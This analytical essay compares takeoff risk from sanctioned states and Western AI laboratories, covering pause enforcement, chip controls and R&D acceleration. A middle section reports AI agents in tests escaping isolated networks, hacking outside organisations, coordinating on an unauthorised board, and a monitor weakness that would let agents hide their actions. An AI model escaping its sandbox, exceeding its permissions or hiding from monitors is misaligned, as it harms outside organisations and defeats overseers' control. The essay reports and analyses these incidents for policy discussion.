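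*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how governments could lose the ability to enforce a pause. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. He rates progress in methods as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget what they know. If methods kept improving for long enough, a single consumer graphics card of the kind North Korea already has might be enough to train a dangerous model, and limits on compute would then be useless.

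The timing of a pause matters too. Barnett points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A sanctioned state would have to train its own model if the leaders stopped before they had one that could automate AI research, but it would need only a copy if they stopped afterwards. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk, and companies have no known way to prove that they have deleted every copy of a model. After a late pause, governments would therefore have to watch small clusters as well as large ones.

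Chips could also leak to sanctioned states. One in 600 of the leading laboratories' chips would supply the 10,000 in the example. Barnett notes that a pause could fail if enough chips escaped monitoring, even if they were a tiny share of the total. Governments that expected a pause might stockpile chips beforehand. If the laboratories bought fewer chips during a pause, prices would probably fall and brokers might sell to customers they would otherwise refuse. A state could hide its chips at many small sites and train one model across all of them. Researchers, including some at frontier companies, are improving this technique and publishing their work.

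### Would the work move somewhere less careful?

Many opponents of a pause expect it to let these states catch up, because careful developers would stop and careless ones would take the lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments see AI as a route to military dominance and that voluntary pauses by the industry cannot change this. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded Scale AI, which sells training data, so both have an interest in AI development continuing.

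Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who support a halt, estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, but the two countries did nothing to stop others, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They base this on comparing the best models from each country. A developer that has caught up may still be a long way from superintelligence.

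So the objection is strong against an American pause, but mainly because of China. After China, a company in one of several richer countries would probably take the lead before Russia did, because these companies can legally buy advanced chips, hire foreigners and sell their services abroad. Iran and North Korea would come much later.

Researchers might also move. Barnett warns that a ban on certain research would be hard to enforce if researchers relocated to countries that refuse to cooperate. Russia could offer them money and freedom from the ban, but they would have few chips and could face sanctions. A country such as the United Arab Emirates, with plenty of money and American chips, would be a more attractive place to continue their work.

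A long pause could still change who is ahead. If every other country joined and Russia did not, Russia would be the only place the work could move. The objection would then apply fully, and the outcome would depend on how well the other countries could keep chips and methods out of Russia.

### How could a pause hold?

Manheim's answer on the Effective Altruism Forum relied on monitoring built into chips, restrictions on cloud computing and export controls. The fall in Russia's recorded chip imports since 2022 gives his answer some support. But chip monitoring isn't ready. Barnett wrote in August 2026 that it needed to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations and would have to withstand attacks by governments. It also wouldn't cover most chips already in use. Manheim expected that without progress on safety, governments would have to keep reconsidering how strong the sanctions needed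 to be.

Scher and colleagues, who work on MIRI's technical governance team, have drafted a much stricter agreement. The United States and China would lead it and try to bring in everyone else. Its main limits are:

- no training run above 10²⁴ FLOP;
- official approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP;
- no cluster larger than 16 H100e outside monitored sites;
- a ban on research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

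Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would find existing clusters through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers. They would also interview researchers, which seems feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute.

Under the agreement, Russia would have to give up training at its current scale, because Sber probably used about five times the maximum compute allowed to train GigaChat 4. Iran and North Korea might have no training runs that large to give up, but they would have to admit inspectors. Countries that refused to join would get no chips, and they could face sanctions and eventually efforts to disrupt their projects.

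The limit on clusters is strict enough for now. In six months, 16 H100e can do about 10²³ operations, one five-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. But if methods kept improving at the published rates, a hidden cluster of that size could match Grok 4 in two to eight years. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that improvement might be slower for such a small run. Because a hidden cluster could still catch up, the agreement also restricts research, a measure its authors describe as controversial and normally a bad idea. The same cluster could run GigaChat 4, so the agreement would not stop a state from using existing models.

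China's membership in the agreement would matter more to the sanctioned states than any clause about them. If Beijing enforced the agreement at its own borders, Russia would lose its main supplier of chips just as the leaders paused. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement did not exist when they wrote. Barnett finds some hope in the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

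Hendrycks and colleagues rely more on threats. They think rivals would sabotage any country's bid for dominance through AI, by hacking the project or, in the extreme, by bombing the data centre. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading powers. For "terrorist groups and small pariah states" they instead propose nonproliferation, in which governments would track advanced chips, stop smuggling and protect model weights from theft.

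Russia fits neither part of the strategy well. It is far behind in AI but has thousands of nuclear weapons, so a threat to bomb a Russian data centre would not be very believable. The same is true of North Korea, to a lesser degree. Iran is more exposed, as the attack on Sharif University showed, whatever the attackers' reasons. Barnett thinks leaders might be unwilling to carry out such threats, but that leaders worried enough to stop their own AI development would probably also act against others.

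Attackers would first have to find the project, and a cluster of 10,000 H100e draws only about 11 megawatts, no more than many factories use. Sabotage seems better suited to the huge sites of the leading laboratories than to a small hidden one. MIRI's researchers do not think anyone knows how to make superintelligence safe, so they consider a strategy inadequate unless it stops everyone, including the country making the threats.

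Chip controls look like the most useful of these measures against the sanctioned states, since all three are short of chips and none can make its own. The controls work slowly and imperfectly, but by the earlier calculation, a state that gets 1,000 chips instead of the 10,000 it wanted loses six months to two years. In a long pause, limits on research would delay these states longer, but they would be much harder to verify, particularly in a closed country.

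### What does North Korea's bomb show?

Manheim was encouraged by nuclear export controls because, he wrote, they had kept "the first two" countries on his list from getting nuclear weapons for decades. His list began with Iran and Russia, but the claim is wrong about Russia, because the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. He may have been thinking of Iran and North Korea, which the reader's question named first. But North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and of the three countries only Iran still has no known nuclear weapon.

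North Korea's nuclear program is the strongest example of a determined government succeeding despite poverty and isolation. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then left and built a bomb while under American sanctions that dated from the Korean War. The United Nations added much broader sanctions after the first test, but North Korea carried out five more. Its lack of money and foreign partners therefore does not prove that it could never run a serious AI project.

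North Korea could make plutonium for a bomb at home with old technology, but it has no such option for advanced AI chips. It has its own uranium, and it built a reactor to a British design from the 1950s that was no longer secret. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium because whoever controls the supply can set the rules. The comparison works even better for North Korea than they suggest, because the country couldn't make an advanced chip at home for many years, however hard it tried.

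A nuclear bomb also needs only a few kilograms of plutonium, and one as powerful as those of 1945 is still a terrible weapon, so North Korea did not have to match the newest American warheads to deter an attack. But a state that wants to start an AI takeoff has to pass the best models in the world, and it needs thousands of chips that become outdated within a few years. A pause would remove much of this difference between AI and nuclear weapons, because the best models would still be those from the year it began.

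In other ways AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. Seismometers around the world can detect a nuclear test, but a training run produces no such signal. Companies sell AI chips by the million for ordinary purposes. A thief can also copy a model's weights, which isn't possible with plutonium, and the owner may not notice.

Motives might change as well. Kim's government wanted nuclear weapons to deter enemies from overthrowing it. A worldwide moratorium might weaken the motive to pursue AI, as Manheim argued, but it could also strengthen it. North Korea has no hope of leading a race against OpenAI, but it might see a chance if everyone else paused.

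The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and only four countries outside it have acquired nuclear weapons: India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. That is a good record by the standards of arms control. Scher and colleagues do not think it would be good enough for superintelligence, because they believe a single country building it could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. North Korea tested its first bomb 20 years after starting its reactor in 1986. If chip controls delayed a secret AI project by as long, the delay would be enough for a pause of a few years, but perhaps not for the halt of several decades that Scher and colleagues think might be necessary.

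## Are private Western laboratories the main source of takeoff risk?

Private Western laboratories are far more likely than North Korea, Iran or Russia to start a takeoff. At least two already use AI heavily in their research, and an outside review found that one is improving its models about twice as fast as before. The laboratories are probably a larger source of takeoff risk than the three states, though this also depends on how carefully each would handle a takeoff. China, which the claim leaves out, could plausibly rival them.

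### Is Anthropic's research speeding up?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development done by its Claude models. The index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or collaborated closely with staff. None of the work Anthropic measured reached AL5.

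Anthropic produced these figures itself, and Claude did much of the measuring. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company took about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model judged how far AI had automated them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. A generous judge could inflate the 26%. If Anthropic used the same method in February, that figure would probably have been inflated too, so the increase since then is more believable than the 26% itself.

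The index measures a share of the work, not the speed of research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. In practice, AI also speeds up tasks that it doesn't lead.

Better evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

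METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4.

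METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's reservations that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Anthropic's earlier documents were more cautious. Its August risk report said that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report released with the model in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This evidence falls well short of showing a sustained doubling.

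These results are closer to METR's than they look. METR compared Anthropic's current pace of research with its past pace, while the risk report compared it with what the pace would be without AI. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the past pace, so AI makes research about 1.7 times as fast. METR also had scores for newer models that Anthropic had not released.

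Other figures from Anthropic sound much more dramatic. According to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company said in a November filing for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already criticised Anthropic's use of surveys because people find it hard to judge such things accurately. If code per engineer has grown 45-fold while progress has only doubled, writing code was probably not the main limit on research.

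Outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusions because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap. This argument is reasonable, but withholding the information also benefits Anthropic commercially because it has competitors.

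The loop has started at Anthropic, but nobody has shown that it would sustain itself without growth in staff and compute. Anthropic's headcount rose more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024, which helps it pay for more chips. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the review.

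### How far has OpenAI got?

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI bases this claim on *Research acceleration* (2026), its own study of its progress. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for every working day of human labour. The median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at customer prices.

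The same post shows why "intern" is a fair word. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents wrote code, monitored training runs and gave technical help, but very little of their output was high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, though they also had many more chips than in 2025.

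OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. AI systems have quickly gained some of the skills this requires. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in 2024 they could reproduce about 20% of the results in a test based on published papers, and fifteen months later they could reproduce nearly all of them. Reproducing a result is much easier than deciding which experiment is worth running, and neither company claims that its AI can reliably make that decision.

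There seems to be no outside review of OpenAI's research pace as deep as METR's, and there is even less public evidence about Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. But these companies also have the chips for such an effort. Nobody has produced comparable evidence of a loop in Russia, Iran or North Korea.

### What went wrong in 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports that copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model were taking a hacking test on an isolated network, and that some of the tasks were deliberately impossible. The agents found and used flaws in OpenAI's own systems to reach the internet. They targeted Hugging Face because they thought its servers might hold data that would help them, and gained access to a limited set of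 data and several accounts.

OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and discussed it on an unauthorised message board. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the test was scored.

Anthropic then disclosed breaches of its own. Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters.

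OpenAI had another failure on 20 September. An agent in training found a gap in the restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. Life.ru's *OpenAI приостановила обучение ряда ИИ-моделей из-за рисков безопасности* reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes but the experiment ran for about another two and a half hours. A month earlier, OpenAI had described a stricter standard for likely breaches of critical security boundaries. Staff should pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

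None of these incidents was a takeoff. The agents did not improve themselves, and the known damage was modest. But if agents can get out of a sealed test today, much more capable ones would probably be hard to supervise during a takeoff. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how a laboratory's takeoff might end than of how likely one is to begin.

### How well do the laboratories restrain themselves?

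After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. After the September incident, it again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A company that cared only about speed would not have paused, but the second pause ended within 11 days of the incident.

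On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on its unreleased Astra model because it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, in the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power given to Astra-class models fell by 59%. Computing power for other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the loss. OpenAI concludes that restricted compute tends to be put to other uses. A pause on one model may therefore do little to slow the laboratory's research as a whole.

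In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. A laboratory can still use a model for research without releasing it. The models behind the recent acceleration at Anthropic were unreleased, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A takeoff could therefore be well under way before any customer saw the model responsible.

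Outside evaluators are a more promising restraint. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. In a pilot review at OpenAI, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they have not verified this. Evaluators can embarrass a laboratory into acting, but no public arrangement appears to let them stop a training run.

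Much of the day-to-day supervision also depends on AI. Each week, Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work for further automated review and pass about 50 of the most serious to people. In one week in July, the company used about 6% of its AI research compute for safety work. Business Today reports that Anthropic calls this a conservative estimate, and that some safety research depends more on people than on compute.

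The American government has added little oversight. On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Earlier that month Trump had called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

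Some laboratory leaders want stronger limits than they now have. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. On 12 September, Amodei also published a call for a slower pace. Less than two months later, Anthropic told investors in its filing that its internal use of Claude was "continuously accelerating our pace of development". Both statements may be sincere, since a company can want everyone to slow down and still try to win until they do.

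### Do laboratories look worse because they reveal more?

This objection has some merit. The public knows about the Hugging Face attack because a Western company detected and disclosed it, and because OpenAI then allowed outsiders to investigate. If an agent escaped from a test at a Russian military institute, people outside Russia might never hear of it. Counting known incidents would therefore make almost any laboratory look more dangerous than almost any secret programme.

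The laboratories are not fully open, however. Life.ru, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside specialists were studying tens of thousands of episodes from recent months, many of them undisclosed. By late October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity involving its agents. The public record of what happens at laboratories is therefore incomplete too, though far less so than the record of what happens in Pyongyang.

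Disclosure also matters less to whether a takeoff starts than to whether it ends badly. The case that the three states are unlikely to start one is based on chip supplies, published models and the difficulty of making advanced chips, not on the absence of reported accidents. A secret cluster would weaken that case, but a state would still need to obtain the chips to build one.

### Would North Korea be worse than DeepMind?

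In an online discussion about slowing AI, one commenter could not see why it would be so much worse for North Korea to destroy the world than for DeepMind to do it. Another replied that DeepMind was much more likely to take alignment (making an AI system pursue what its makers intend) seriously enough to study what was happening inside its models, and that it might change its plans if it found a model plotting to kill everyone. The second commenter concluded that an AI DeepMind finally deployed would be less likely to be dangerous than one North Korea deployed.

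Private Western laboratories do have a real safety advantage. They employ safety researchers, monitor their agents and have stopped some training when things went wrong. The sanctioned states have shown nothing comparable. A state might also want to do harm, in which case an AI that obeyed it perfectly would still be dangerous to others.

But a hostile government does not want to lose control of its own AI. Kim Jong Un has as much reason as anyone to fear a system that would remove him from power. A state that understood this might be cautious, but caution would help little if its researchers didn't know how to test a model for hidden aims. If Bensinger is right that nobody knows how to make such AI safe, it makes little difference whether a hostile state or a private laboratory builds it.

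The second commenter also conceded that the comparison is irrelevant if North Korea cannot develop such an AI at all. The commenter thought North Korea would be more likely to succeed if researchers in democracies went right up to the legal limit, because weaker organisations are better at copying and adapting than at inventing. The first commenter doubted that governments could agree on a limit as vague as "close to AGI", and expected any agreement to use a simple limit, such as a cap on compute.

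The first commenter then concluded that if DeepMind is hurrying to beat North Korea, it has little reason to go much faster than North Korea does. The laboratories are so far ahead that they could slow down a great deal and still keep their lead. Competition with the three sanctioned states is therefore a weak argument for racing, and competition with China would be a stronger one.

### Where does China belong in the comparison?

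China is by far the strongest candidate among states. It has received about a tenth of the world's new AI compute since 2022, and its best models are only months behind the American ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from the Arena leaderboard, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and Alibaba's had 1,449. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer Anthropic's answer only about 58% of the time, although these votes do not measure how well a model does AI research.

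Unlike any of the sanctioned states, China could also create a project on the scale of the largest Western laboratory by pooling all the AI chips in the country. Epoch's estimates imply that it had roughly 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, somewhat more than OpenAI was using. The government would have to take the chips from companies and their customers, and getting so many different kinds to work together would be difficult, but it would not need to buy more from abroad.

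China's position may get worse. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output of computing power, as a share of Nvidia's, could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Chinese AI companies are also short of money, since the six leading ones earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. These weaknesses make a takeoff less likely to start in China than in the United States, but China is still well ahead of Russia.

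Including China also blurs the claim's contrast between states and private laboratories, because most of China's leading models come from companies. DeepSeek and Alibaba are private developers that the Chinese government could direct, so a takeoff at either would be neither a rogue state's project nor a Western one.

Leaving China out matters most when people use the claim to argue for a pause. A pause need not fail because of North Korea, Iran or Russia, since all three are weak, but that does not mean America could safely pause alone.

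### What happens when the risks are multiplied out?

An actor's takeoff risk is the chance that it starts a takeoff multiplied by the chance that the takeoff would end badly. Nobody knows either number for any actor, so the values here are only illustrations. Suppose the Western laboratories together have a 20% chance of starting a takeoff, and that it would have a 5% chance of ending badly. Their risk is then 1%. Suppose a sanctioned state has only a 0.1% chance of starting one, but that it would certainly end badly. Its risk is then 0.1%, a tenth of the laboratories'.

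The assumption of certain disaster is about as unfavourable to the state as possible, and it still does not make up for a starting chance 200 times lower. Three such states would have a combined risk of roughly 0.3%. To reverse the order for a single state by changing one number, we would have to believe one of these:

- a laboratory's takeoff would end badly less than 0.5% of the time;
- the laboratories have less than a 2% chance of starting one;
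- the state has more than a 1% chance of starting one.

Smaller changes can also reverse it if they come together.

| Case | Laboratories' risk | One sanctioned state's risk | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 20% × 5% = 1% | 0.1% × 100% = 0.1% | Laboratories |
| Laboratories are far safer | 20% × 0.4% = 0.08% | 0.1% × 100% = 0.1% | State |
| The state is far more capable | 20% × 5% = 1% | 1.5% × 100% = 1.5% | State |
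| Both change moderately | 20% × 2% = 0.4% | 0.5% × 100% = 0.5% | State |
| Nobody knows how to make AI safe | 20% × 90% = 18% | 0.1% × 90% = 0.09% | Laboratories |
| A long pause by the laboratories | 1% × 5% = 0.05% | 0.2% × 100% = 0.2% | State |

The second row is hard to believe because, in 2026, one company's agents attacked another firm for days before the company found out. That company can hardly expect to supervise a takeoff with a failure rate below one in 200. The third row is easier to imagine, but it would probably require a large supply of Chinese chips or a much cheaper way to train AI. The fifth row is roughly Bensinger's view, and it supports the claim most strongly.

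The last row shows why ranking the sources of risk is, by itself, a poor guide to policy. After a long pause, the state is the larger danger, but the total risk has fallen from 1.1% to 0.25%. A pause would raise the total only if it increased the state's chance of starting a takeoff to more than 1.05%, over ten times the original value. Opponents of a pause need to argue that the increase would be that large, or that another source poses a large risk.

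China is the most obvious candidate for a country whose risk could match the laboratories' 1%. It would do so if it had a 3% chance of starting a takeoff and that takeoff had a one-in-three chance of ending badly. People disagree widely about how a Chinese takeoff would go, but neither number is outlandish. Bringing any sanctioned state's risk near the laboratories' would require a much less plausible assumption.

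Treating the laboratories as one actor hides differences in how careful they are. Suppose there are five, each with a 4% chance of starting a takeoff. If a takeoff starts, the chance that it ends badly is 2% at each of four careful laboratories and 17% at a careless fifth. The average is still 5% and the total risk is still 1%, but the careless laboratory accounts for about two-thirds of that total. Most of the evidence on safety practices comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which may not be typical.

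### Are the two risks separate?

The multiplication treats a takeoff by a laboratory and a takeoff by a state as separate events, but they are connected. A sanctioned state's most plausible route to takeoff is to steal an automated AI researcher, which it can do only if a laboratory has built one.

Suppose there is a 25% chance that a laboratory builds such a system. If it does, the state has a 0.37% chance of stealing it, finding enough chips and starting a takeoff. If no laboratory does, the state has a 0.01% chance of managing it alone. The state's overall chance is then

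25% × 0.37% + 75% × 0.01% = 0.1%

The state's chance is still 0.1%, but more than nine-tenths of it now depends on the laboratories. If they stopped before building the system, the chance would fall to 0.01%, at least until cheaper training began to raise it again. Better security would also reduce the state's chance, even if the laboratories continued their research.

A laboratory's risk can also depend on the states that steal from it. A laboratory that discovered a theft might skip safety tests to stay ahead of the thief, which would raise its 5% chance of a bad ending. The American government might even encourage it to hurry. North Korea could then make a takeoff more dangerous without having the chips to start one.
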